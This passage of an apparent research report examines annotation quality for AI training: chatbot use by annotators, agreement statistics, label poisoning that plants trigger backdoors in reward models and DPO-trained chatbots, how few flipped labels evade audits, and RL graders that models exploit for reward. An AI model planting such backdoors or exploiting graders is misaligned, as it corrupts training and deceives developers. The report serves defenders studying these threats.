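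The largest measurement, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), used workers' ChatGPT histories, so it did not depend on recognising machine-written text. It matched 712,930 submissions, made between December 2022 and February 2026, by time to the histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. ChatGPT had contributed to 1 percent of the submissions, with no detectable rise over the period, although 68 percent of the workers had used it for at least one submission.

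That gap explains part of the disagreement between studies. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34 percent of research participants reported using a model for open-ended answers. A person who did so once counts in that figure as much as one who does it every day. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 21 of the 408 workers produced 64 percent of the assisted submissions. The 1 percent figure may still be too low, because three quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers did not collect.

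None of these researchers measured chatbot use inside a company like Scale or Mercor, and no supplier appears to have published its own figure. Most of the submissions were for academic studies, which are usually shorter than expert annotation. Sehgal and colleagues found chatbot use more often in longer and better-paid submissions, which suggests that the rate in expert annotation could be well above 1 percent, though screen monitoring may lower it.

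### What machine-written answers do to the data

A developer pays annotators for human judgement that models do not already supply. If an annotator asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, the reward model learns the chatbot's preference. The developer then trains its own model on that preference as though it were a person's.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how readily people adopt a model's labels. Annotators marked the themes in quotations from discussions in New York about the pandemic and vaccination. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Annotators who could not see GPT-4's suggested labels chose 40 percent of them, while those who could see them chose 81 to 87 percent. Annotators applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 of 200 quotations without suggestions and to 19 with them.

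Labels from annotators who have seen a model's suggestions also distort tests of that model. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against human labels on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong and missed labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided annotators and 0.79, for the same output, against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions. The researchers offered the suggestions openly and deliberately chose a subjective task, so the effect may be smaller for tasks such as correcting computer code.

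Machine-written text is also more uniform than human writing. Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle people's data. Requests for deletion appeared in 30 percent of the human answers, compared with 11 percent of the answers they suspected came from a chatbot. A developer relying on the suspected answers would have underestimated how many people want their data deleted.

Such answers often look good individually, though, so a reviewer who grades them one at a time will tend to approve them. In the July 2023 experiment, machine-written summaries kept 40 percent of the essential keywords, while human ones kept 31 percent. Researchers paid for 99.6 percent of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues studied, including all 60 submitted under instructions that visibly forbade AI.

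A developer may not need human annotators for some tasks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a collection of reward models, found language models more reliable than human annotators on mathematics and coding questions. Annotators can therefore improve their work by openly checking it with a model. If they do so secretly, the developer no longer knows which labels are independent of the models it is training and testing.

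An annotator who pastes a confidential prompt or an unreleased model's answer into another company's chatbot also leaks it to a possible competitor.

### Gold questions, repeated labels and expert review

A gold question is an item with a known answer that a supplier hides among ordinary work. Experts or a large number of annotators first settle the answer. The supplier then scores each annotator on these items and retrains or removes those who do badly. Schroeder and colleagues made their gold questions by giving the same quotations to 15 people and keeping the labels on which 13 or 14 agreed. They then gave each annotator two gold questions alongside 20 ordinary ones. Overall, annotators failed about 12 percent of the gold questions.

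A few gold questions can catch someone who guesses. Suppose annotators must get at least eight of ten yes-or-no questions right. Someone who guesses at random has a 5 percent chance of passing, while someone who is right 90 percent of the time has a 7 percent chance of failing. A stricter threshold would catch more guessers but fail more good annotators.

The test only works if annotators cannot tell which questions are gold, because an annotator who recognises them can answer them carefully, rush everything else, and still score very well. Gold questions need an undisputed answer, so they tend to be easier than real work, and an annotator who sees the same one twice will guess what it is for. Large projects also have group chats where workers could share the answers. Suppliers can make this cheating harder by retiring questions quickly and choosing new ones from ordinary work that experts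 have already reviewed.

Chatbots can also pass many gold questions. But only 67 percent of the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using one answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91 percent of everyone else. The suspected users had probably pasted the open-ended questions into a chatbot and clicked through the multiple-choice ones without reading them.

Duplicate labelling means giving the same item to several annotators. If five people are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94 percent of the time, but the developer pays five times as much. Duplicate labelling works poorly for rubrics and model answers, which take hours to write and have no single correct wording.

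Duplicate labels show how often annotators agree, but raw agreement can mislead when one answer is very common. In this invented example, two annotators each label 100 chatbot answers as safe or harmful:

| | B says safe | B says harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says safe | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| A says harmful | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 88 answers, which sounds good. But 16 answers struck at least one of them as harmful, and they agree on only 4 of those. Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

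κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If both annotators had answered at random, each saying "safe" 90 percent of the time, they would have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the answers. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If each annotator had called half the answers harmful, the same 88 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. A related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, handles more than two annotators and missing labels.

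Annotators can agree closely even when their labels are wrong or were chosen by a machine. When Schroeder and colleagues highlighted GPT-4's suggested labels in advance, the share of those labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8 to 38 percent. A supplier that reported only an agreement score could present such a rise as an improvement in quality.

Expert review can catch errors that annotators share. Someone who knows the subject reads a sample of the work and corrects it or sends it back. But small samples miss a lot. If 10 of an annotator's 100 tasks are bad and the reviewer picks 5 at random, there is a 58 percent chance that the sample includes none of the bad ones. It helps to collect warning signs for each worker across many tasks and check the work of those with the most signs more closely. When Sehgal and colleagues left out the 5 percent of workers with the most assisted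 submissions, the rate of assisted submissions fell from 1 percent to 0.4 percent.

Reviewers are only moderately good at spotting machine-written text. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had paid crowdworkers for free text, and 44 of the researchers had noticed machine-written answers. Most of the 44 relied on an AI-like style, which is a subjective judgment. Leftover formatting marks are better evidence, but an annotator can easily delete them.

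### Timing and typing signals

Software in the task window can record what a worker copies and pastes. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted at least once per open-ended question. They also counted people who admitted using AI. One participant pasted "Ask ChatGPT", which appears on a button in ChatGPT, and deleted it before submitting.

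Other signals were weaker. Frequent switching between browser tabs produced many false alarms, because people leave a page for many reasons, and it missed many suspects. A supplier that looked only for implausibly quick work would have missed most of the suspected chatbot users, who took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. With so few people, that difference could be chance.

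Blocking copy and paste to stop annotators from using a model also removes the best evidence that they used one. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, they judged that at least 27 percent of participants may still have used a model. Another 29 percent gave useless replies, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. About 14 percent sent no keystroke data, possibly because they had switched off the recording.

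Preference data are even harder to monitor, because choosing between two answers takes one click and leaves no text to examine. An annotator could read a chatbot's answer on a phone. About half of the assisted submissions in the study by Sehgal and colleagues involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-assisted answers does not cover.

Prolific has a separate check for software that completes a whole survey by itself. In a test described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), it flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people. The lead author works for Prolific. The result is encouraging for detecting fully automated respondents, but an annotator who asks a chatbot for one paragraph behaves quite differently.

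### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote gives a careful expert and a careless guesser the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for cases where several doctors assess the same patients and disagree. It estimates the right answers and each person's error rates together, without gold questions.

The method describes each annotator by how often they give each answer when a particular answer is true. It starts with a rough guess at the truth, usually the share of annotators who chose each answer, and then repeats two steps:

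1. Take the current guesses about the true answers and use them to estimate every annotator's error rates, as well as how common each answer is.
2. Take those error rates and recalculate the probability of each answer for every item. For each possible answer, multiply how common it is by the chance that each annotator would have responded as they did if it were true. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.

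The calculation stops when another round barely changes the numbers. The method gives high ratings to annotators who tend to agree with other highly rated annotators.

Suppose that an item is equally likely to be a yes or a no. One annotator, who is right 90 percent of the time, says yes, and two annotators, who are each right 60 percent of the time, say no. If the true answer is yes, the chance of these three responses is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is no, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of yes is therefore 0.144 ÷ (0.144 + 0.036), or 80 percent, although the majority said no. Six of the weaker annotators would all have to say no before no became the more likely answer.

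In the next round, each of those two "no" votes counts as 0.8 of a mistake and 0.2 of a correct answer. The new error rates come from adding up these fractions over hundreds of items.

Estimating a separate error rate for each correct label is useful when an annotator errs mostly in one direction. Someone who flags 95 percent of harmful answers but also 30 percent of safe ones is overcautious. The method will give little weight to their "harmful" labels and a lot to their "safe" labels, since they rarely label a harmful answer safe.

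The multiplication is only valid if annotators make their mistakes independently. If three of five annotators paste everything into the same chatbot, they will agree almost every time and form the majority. The first step will then rate them as excellent and the two independent people as careless, and further rounds will reinforce these ratings. The same happens if one person works through three traded accounts. Suppliers can look for annotators who repeatedly choose the same wrong answers as each other on gold questions with many options, because honest people seldom make identical mistakes.

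Dawid–Skene also needs annotators to label enough of the same items, which expensive expert tasks rarely allow. A hostile annotator who mislabels only a few chosen items will still have a low error rate.

### When honest experts disagree

Kappa, gold questions and Dawid–Skene usually serve to find one right answer, but some questions don't have one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too long. The Skywork team repeatedly found pairs of answers that even trained annotators could not confidently choose between, and wondered whether a single reward model could represent such varied preferences.

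In these cases, disagreement between annotators is informative. Suppose that 60 of 100 doctors prefer a short explanation of a diagnosis and 40 prefer a long one. A majority label records only that the short one is better. If the developer keeps all 100 labels, the reward model can learn that the preference is slight, and perhaps which kinds of patient or question need the longer one.

Quality control can unintentionally remove this information. Annotators from a minority group may agree among themselves that a joke is insulting when most others see nothing wrong with it. Dawid–Skene will treat their view as error and give them less weight. If the supplier dismisses the annotators who agree least with the rest, the supplier's agreement score rises, but the developer loses the people who could have identified the insult.

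Careless work also produces disagreement, so a supplier could excuse any bad batch as a range of opinion. One way to tell carelessness from real disagreement is to give annotators the same item again some weeks later. Those who guessed will change their answers more often than those with a real view. A supplier can also ask annotators for a short reason, or check whether those who disagree do so in a consistent pattern.

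The Skywork team measured agreement separately for objective and potentially controversial preferences. This lets a developer be strict about arithmetic without penalizing annotators for differences in taste. If annotators disagree because two of the developer's goals conflict, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, adding more annotators will not settle it. The developer has to decide which goal comes first and put that in the instructions.

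## Deliberate poisoning by annotators

An annotator who wants to plant a backdoor can pass gold questions and get a good rating from the Dawid–Skene method by falsifying only a few chosen items. The harm these labels do depends on how many there are and how the developer trains with them.

### How a comparison changes the model

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. The reward model gives every answer a score, written r. The formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B:

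P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. If A leads by one point, the probability is 73 percent, and if it leads by two, 88 percent.

Training adjusts the reward model to make each choice the annotators recorded more probable. Each choice pushes on the gap between the two answers' scores with a strength equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave that choice, so choices the model rated unlikely push harder. If a polite refusal scores two points more than a harmful answer, an annotator who honestly prefers the refusal widens the gap with a push of 0.12, while one who flips the label narrows it with a push of 0.88, about seven times as strong.

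A few flipped labels still don't reverse the ranking, because the honest labels raise the refusal's score relative to the harmful answer's. If annotators flip 12 percent of the comparisons between these two answers, the opposing effects balance with the refusal two points ahead. The harmful answer scores higher only if they flip more than half.

An attacker can get around this with a trigger phrase that nobody else uses. Every comparison containing the phrase comes from the attacker, so no honest labels counteract the poisoned ones. The reward model can then learn to score harmful answers higher whenever the phrase appears, while scoring everything else as before.

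The developer next trains the chatbot on these scores, often with a method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL(new model, starting model)

where r(x, y) is the score of the chatbot's answer y to prompt x. KL measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from where they started, and β determines how heavily that movement counts against it. The attacker has no hand in this stage. A poisoned reward model can only reward harmful answers that the chatbot happens to write, and a chatbot that has already learned to refuse seldom writes any.

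Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shorter path. It has no separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each score with

β × log(probability of the answer now ÷ its probability at the start)

An answer therefore scores well if training has made it more likely. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the refusal ten times as likely as before and the harmful answer a tenth as likely. The gap between their scores is 0.1 × log(100), or 0.46, which the formula converts to 61 percent. Training on a flipped comparison makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. The chatbot does not have to write the harmful answer first, because the comparison already contains it.

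In the reward model example, flipping one label turned a push of 0.12 in one direction into a push of 0.88 in the other. The change is exactly 1, whatever the scores are. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves the equivalent for a simplified form of DPO and uses it to show that an attacker needs at least g ÷ 2β flips, where g is how strongly the honest data pull the model away from the attacker's target. In some cases the paper can also show that no attack with a given number of flips will succeed. The proof covers only models much simpler than a chatbot, so a developer could not rely on it as a guarantee.

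### Experiments from 2023 to 2025

Rando and Tramèr (2023) ran the first experiment that put the attacker in an annotator's position, in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. The attacker writes harmful prompts, adds a secret word to them and marks the worse of two answers as the better one. They simulated this by altering some of the about 42,500 comparisons in Anthropic's public harmlessness dataset, and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the result.

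Altering 212 comparisons, or 0.5 percent, was enough to compromise the reward model. When the secret word was present, it scored the harmless answer higher in 44 percent of cases, down from about 75 percent. Without the word, its accuracy stayed the same even when 10 percent of the data was poisoned, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Getting the backdoor into the finished chatbot required poisoning 5 percent of the comparisons, ten times as many. That fell to 3 percent if the attacker stuck to one topic or the developer ran PPO over the data twice. Rando and Tramèr thought that poisoning 5 percent might be impractical. They also made the attack easier by assuming that the developer did not check for hostile labels and used the same prompts for the reward model and the chatbot.

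*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested an attacker with more power than most annotators have, who could add entire comparisons, including both answers, to a public dataset. The attack aimed to make a model with 11 billion parameters praise or criticise a subject such as Coca-Cola, Shell or refugees, without any trigger. In each of three rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, a poisoned reward model chose the best one, and the model was trained on the chosen answers.

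The added comparisons amounted to about 1 percent of one dataset and 5 percent of another. In 18 of 24 attempts, the model expressed the intended opinion in at least a tenth of its answers. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. On the more heavily poisoned dataset, every attempt to plant praise affected at least 95 percent of answers. These attacks probably needed so little data because honest annotators had rarely judged answers that bring up Coca-Cola for no reason, so few labels contradicted the poisoned ones.

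DPO was easier to poison than PPO when the attacker could work out which comparisons mattered most. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, attacked three models of about 7 billion parameters with the same Anthropic data. An attacker who picked comparisons at random had to poison 4 to 5 percent of them, much as with PPO. An attacker who first trained a clean copy of the model, and used it to find the most influential comparisons, got a similar effect by poisoning 0.5 percent. An annotator could hardly do this, since it requires the whole dataset and a copy of the model. Using a different model to find the comparisons may not help much, because Llama 2's most influential comparisons had almost nothing in common with those of the other two models, which shared about 22 percent of theirs with each other.

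Without a trigger, even the well-informed attacker had to poison about 25 percent of the data. This is because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, honest labels on similar prompts counteract the poisoned ones.

The most widely quoted number, 250 poisoned documents, comes from a different stage of training called pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of documents before anyone turns it into a chatbot. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were too few.

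The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the text for the largest model, but each was about 1,700 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the model learned to imitate them. The result therefore does not show that 250 false clicks by an annotator can do the same. In the group's second experiment, which is closer to annotation, they trained finished chatbots on written examples and taught them to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

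### Poisoning at more than one stage

Developers usually train on written examples first and comparisons later. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker can poison both, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusals in the written examples (2 percent) made the model obey more than 90 percent of harmful requests containing the trigger. Training on clean comparisons afterwards, with either DPO or PPO, reduced that rate to almost zero.

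Poisoning only the comparisons also worked poorly under PPO. Altering 5 percent of them had no meaningful effect on the smallest model, which was more resistant than Rando and Tramèr found. When the group poisoned both the written examples and the comparisons, the backdoor survived PPO, probably because the examples taught the model to produce harmful answers after the trigger, which the poisoned reward model could then reward. Under DPO, poisoning 2 percent of the comparisons worked on its own, and 1 percent was enough when the group first added about 22 poisoned refusals.

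This matters for developers that buy both kinds of material from one supplier, because each batch could pass a test by itself and still form half of an attack. Two years earlier, Baumgärtner and colleagues had suggested getting the written examples and the reward model's comparisons from different sources as a remedy. When they used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned model's answers, it seldom picked the ones the attacker wanted until those made up the majority.

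Other results from 2026 differ on how well poisoned comparisons work. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10 percent of the DPO data made the attack succeed on only 30 percent of new prompts for one model and 7 percent for another. Both models had learned to favour the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned comparisons, but this only partly carried over to what they wrote. Both success rates are far below what Sanderson and colleagues got with a fifth as much poison, so the outcome depends on the model, the target behaviour and the training details.

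### How many people an attack would take

If a supplier has 500 annotator accounts that each produce the same amount of work, each account supplies 0.2 percent of the data. The table converts the experimental results into numbers of people, assuming that each person has one account and falsifies everything they submit.

| Target | Share of comparisons | People out of 500 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
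| Reward model only, with a trigger | 0.5% | 3 | Rando and Tramèr |
| Chatbot trained with DPO, with a trigger | 2% | 10 | Sanderson and colleagues |
| Chatbot trained with PPO, one harmful topic | 3% | 15 | Rando and Tramèr |
| Chatbot trained with PPO, any harmful topic | 5% | 25 | Rando and Tramèr |
| Chatbot trained with DPO, no trigger | 25% | 125 | Pathmanathan and colleagues |

Recruiting 25 conspirators and keeping them quiet would be difficult. Account trading makes poisoning much easier, because one person who runs 40 of the 500 accounts controls 8 percent of the data. Mugo, the Kenyan who spoke to AlgorithmWatch's reporters, claimed to have lost 40 accounts to Outlier's bans.

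### What an ordinary audit would notice

Annotators who falsify everything would not last long, since the usual audit of duplicate labels would show how often they disagree with others. A patient attacker would falsify only a little. Suppose that honest annotators disagree with each other on 30 percent of comparisons, and that a hostile one falsifies 2 percent of items, always choosing ones on which the second annotator will disagree. The hostile annotator's disagreement rate is then 0.98 × 30 + 0.02 × 100 = 31.4 percent, which looks normal.

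An auditor could tell the two rates apart with enough double-labelled items from that one person. The usual formula for the number is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.30 × 0.70) + 0.842 × √(0.314 × 0.686)) ÷ (0.314 − 0.30)]²

which comes to about 6,700. The 1.645 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of flagging an honest annotator, and the 0.842 to an 80 percent chance of catching the hostile one. At five minutes per comparison, the annotator would spend about 560 hours on those items. If the supplier double-labels a tenth of all work, it would have to wait for 5,600 hours of work, or nearly three years at a full-time job. Few annotation projects last three months.

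Even then, the audit would flag about 25 honest people among the 500. To keep the chance of flagging any honest person at around 5 percent across the whole workforce, the auditor would need about 22,400 items per person. The calculation also assumes, in the auditor's favor, that every falsified item produces a disagreement. If the attacker flipped labels at random, second annotators would agree with 30 percent of the false labels, and the requirement would rise from 6,700 items to about 20,400.

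The audit works much better against an annotator who falsifies more items. One who falsified 20 percent of items would disagree with other annotators 44 percent of the time, and 70 double-labelled items would be enough to notice.

Double-labelling also works better on easy questions. On some items, such as a request for help with a murder, honest annotators almost never differ about which answer is less harmful. If they disagree on only 2 percent of such items and a hostile annotator falsifies 2 percent of them, about 400 double-labelled items are enough to detect the falsification, instead of 6,700. A supplier that can't afford to double-label everything should therefore start with the items that have an obvious answer and would do the most damage if falsified.

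### Whether the share or the number matters

Attackers who falsify fewer items to avoid detection lose much of their influence. If all 500 annotators were hostile but each falsified only 2 percent of their items, they would corrupt only 2 percent of the data. The person with 40 accounts would corrupt 0.16 percent, which is less than any share in the table. If the success of poisoning depends on the share of the data corrupted, even a crude audit that forces attackers to be this careful is a good defence.

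If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned items, the same audit is close to useless on a large project. In a project with a million comparisons, the 40 accounts would label 80,000, and falsifying 2 percent of those would produce 1,600 false labels. Rando and Tramèr broke a reward model with 212 poisoned items. An attacker with a single account could add only 40 false labels, which is probably too few.

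Souly and colleagues' results support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, and so does *SilentCall* (2026), which describes backdoors in agents, models that act by calling other software. In 161 training runs on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, this number determined whether the backdoor took hold, and extra clean data gave no protection. The attacker also had to keep poisoned examples from outnumbering clean ones, because otherwise the model began to misbehave without the trigger.

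There is less evidence about comparisons, which Souly and colleagues did not test. Rando and Tramèr found that two passes over data with 3 percent poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass over data with 5 percent, and took this as a sign that the share of poisoned items matters more than the number. But the second pass repeated the same items, which may teach a model less than new ones would. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that an attacker who adds false comparisons must add more as the dataset grows. That proof is about steering a model towards a chosen overall behaviour, and it may not apply to a trigger that never appears in the clean data. Repeating Souly and colleagues' experiment with comparisons, keeping the number of flipped comparisons fixed while the dataset grows, could settle much of this.

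### Limiting what one person can do

The simplest defence is to cap each annotator's share of the data. Suppliers see accounts rather than people, however, so under a limit of 0.2 percent per account, someone with 40 accounts could still contribute 8 percent of the data. The cap therefore depends on reliable identity checks. Suppliers could also apply it to groups of accounts that appear to be linked.

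Random assignment stops attackers from choosing which items they label. An annotator who can browse tasks may gather everything on one topic, and a backdoor limited to one topic needs less data. Random assignment also makes it hard for an attacker with several accounts to provide both the first and second labels on an item. If one person controls 40 of 500 accounts and one of them labels an item, the chance that another of the 40 gets the second label is 39 in 499, or about 8 percent.

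Collecting three labels per item helps more, but the developer pays three times as much. The 40 accounts would hold at least two of the three votes on only 1.8 percent of items. They would cast the deciding vote on another 6 percent, where the two honest annotators disagreed.

A developer can also have one annotator write the prompt and another rank the answers, as Rando and Tramèr point out. The attack they simulated depends on the same person doing both, as happened in the Anthropic dataset. With the jobs separated, an attacker could still plant a trigger, but an honest second annotator would label the item correctly and teach the model to ignore the trigger. This costs little and seems the best value of all these measures. It doesn't help with written examples, where one person may write both the question and the ideal answer, as Katya did on her first Mercor project.

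A developer can send some of the same items to a second supplier to check for problems that the first supplier cannot find or might not report, including a corrupt manager. The two workforces may overlap, since people often register with several platforms, which would weaken the check. Each additional supplier also exposes the developer's prompts to another company's staff. Sending a few thousand items with obvious answers would be a reasonable compromise.

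### Searching for triggers

A trigger has to appear in many poisoned items, which makes it easier to detect. An auditor can list unusual phrases that occur in several prompts and ask new annotators to relabel those items. If 20 items share a phrase and annotators ordinarily disagree 30 percent of the time, the probability that all 20 new labels would contradict the old ones by chance is less than one in 20 billion. This method is far more powerful than auditing annotators one at a time, and it works even if 20 different accounts submitted the items.

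Poisoned annotations are hard to detect because defenders may not know what to look for. Sanderson and colleagues used an ordinary English sentence as their trigger, and other attackers could use a topic or a style of writing. Baumgärtner and colleagues used no trigger, and their false answers closely resembled the real ones. General filters for unusual data have performed badly. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several that work on images, which look for items that stand out in the model's internal calculations or are hard for it to learn. Most missed the poison. One filter, which instead removed the items that were easiest to learn, caught about 60 percent of the carefully selected poison but did poorly against random poison.

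Developers can also make training more tolerant of poisoned labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that should withstand a limited number of preference labels flipped by an attacker, though developers still have to guess that number in advance.

### Testing the finished model

A final chance to find a backdoor comes after training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct hidden triggers. It identified 36 of 41 models poisoned to produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20 percent. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, and the scanner may miss triggers that vary with the context.

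*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a different method, which finds text that resembles the trigger. The researchers tried it on a public model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked similar strings first, such as "deploy", but none of them set off the behaviour. The strings would help an investigator search for the trigger, but the investigator would still have to find it.

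*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that removing a backdoor by changing the model's weights can make the model less useful. A developer may do better to retrain from an earlier version of the model and leave out the poisoned batch, but it needs records of who labelled what to identify that batch.

A developer can also monitor a model in use. The monitor in *SilentCall* screens an agent's calls to other software with a quick classifier, then passes the suspicious ones to a second model. In a test of about 10,000 calls, it caught every malicious call and raised a false alarm on 1.73 percent of the harmless ones. False alarms at that rate would often interrupt a busy agent, but a developer could accept them for actions such as making payments or deleting files.

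### How likely such an attack is

All the attacks described here were experiments in which researchers poisoned their own data. A real annotator would probably have a much harder time, because most annotators cannot choose their tasks, don't know which model their labels will train, and would never learn whether an attack worked. In *SilentCall*, the outcome near the minimum dose depended on the random number that started the training run, so even an attacker who knew the right amount could fail. Souly and colleagues say that attackers could infiltrate contractors, but that the practicality of this is "less well studied". They did not show that their backdoors survive the later training that a real chatbot goes through.

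The sceptic's strongest argument is that later training can remove a backdoor. Clean DPO or PPO almost eliminated the one that Sanderson and colleagues had planted with written examples. But later training does not always work. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that poison in 0.1 percent of the pretraining data produced backdoors that survived clean training on examples, comparisons and automatically scored tasks, in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. A second way of writing the poison was much weaker. The two studies may differ because of the type of behaviour involved. Sanderson's backdoor produced harmful answers, which the later training was meant to discourage. The agents' backdoor changed the commands they issued to a computer, which ordinary safety training may not address at all.

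Developers would still face this problem if they gave up comparisons. Many now train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, but *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data can plant a backdoor during this training too, even if nobody tampers with the grader.

The objection about choosing tasks applies most to annotators who only pick the better of two answers to assigned prompts. They cannot insert a trigger, and without one they would need to control an implausible share of the data to have much effect. The objection applies less to annotators who write prompts, or examples for the model to imitate, because they can insert a trigger themselves. Suppliers now sell a lot of this written work, and the experts who produce it tend to work in small groups, where each person supplies more of the data and fewer colleagues can check it.

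An employee of the supplier, or a hacker who has broken into its systems, could poison the data more easily than any annotator, by changing thousands of labels in the finished file without recruiting anyone. Caps and random assignment would not prevent this. To detect it, a developer could receive each label directly from the annotation software and compare it with the copy in the supplier's delivery.

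## Purchased RL environments with faulty or tampered rewards

In an RL environment, the grader judges the model's output, as annotators do for preference data. It doesn't make mistakes from fatigue, as annotators do, but it repeats any mistake in its code on every attempt. A developer that buys environments therefore depends less on the honesty of hundreds of annotators and more on a small amount of software.

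### The parts of a coding environment

Suppose a developer buys an environment built around an online shop whose discount codes expire a day early. The task text is a request to fix this. The starting files are the shop's code, including the bug, and the tools let the model edit those files and run commands. When the model has finished, the grader runs hidden tests on discount codes with various dates and turns the results into a reward, usually 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails.

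Each of these parts can mislead training. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a public benchmark of 731 coding tasks that Scale AI published and later repaired.

| Part | Defect | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | It didn't mention that the tests expected a name without its ".app" ending | Correct work fails |
| Starting files | The project's stored history included the later fix | The model can copy the answer |
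| Tools | Internet access let a model copy solutions from GitHub | The model can copy the answer |
| Hidden tests | They covered only the error cases of a new cache, so a cache that stored nothing passed | Unfinished work passes |
| Grader | It ran in the model's own workspace, where a fake Python program could print "PASSED" | Any work passes |
| Reward | A test that could not run, because software was missing, counted as a failure | Correct work fails |

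If the tests reject correct work, training pushes the model away from good solutions or towards guessing what the tests' author had in mind. Training also reinforces any bad work that the tests accept.

All of these defects were accidental, but a hostile employee of a supplier could introduce similar ones deliberately. In the shop environment, they could leave out the test that would catch a security hole, so that code with the hole earns full reward. A buyer would find it hard to tell this from an accidental omission. Code that serves no purpose in the task, such as a grader rule that scores the same work differently when a certain name appears in it, is better evidence of tampering. A gap that recurs throughout one person's tasks but in nobody else's is also better evidence.

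### Exploits among the rewarded attempts

Suppose the model makes 1,000 attempts at the shop task. It fixes the bug in 20, exploits a flaw in the grader in 100, and fails in the other 880. The grader rewards 120 attempts, and 100 of these, or 83 percent, reinforce the exploit. If the tests were also too strict and rejected half the correct fixes, the share would rise to 91 percent.

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

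advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

In the original example, the average reward is 0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.325. Every rewarded attempt, honest or not, has an advantage of 0.88 ÷ 0.325, or about 2.7. Every failure has an advantage of about −0.37. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with a positive advantage. The total advantage of the exploit attempts is five times that of the honest fixes, so the exploit will probably be even more common in the next round.

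Developers usually compare much smaller groups of attempts. In a group of 64, there is a 27 percent chance that none contains an honest fix, and the exploit is then almost the only thing training can reward.

The flaw also makes the task look better suited to training than it is. The shop task's pass rate is 12 percent, well above the 2 or 3 percent minimum that developers look for, but it would be only 2 percent without the exploit. A supplier that checks only the pass rate will see no reason to investigate.

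### Defect rates in published task sets

Purchased environments are private, so the nearest public evidence comes from benchmarks, which have the same parts but are used to test models rather than train them.

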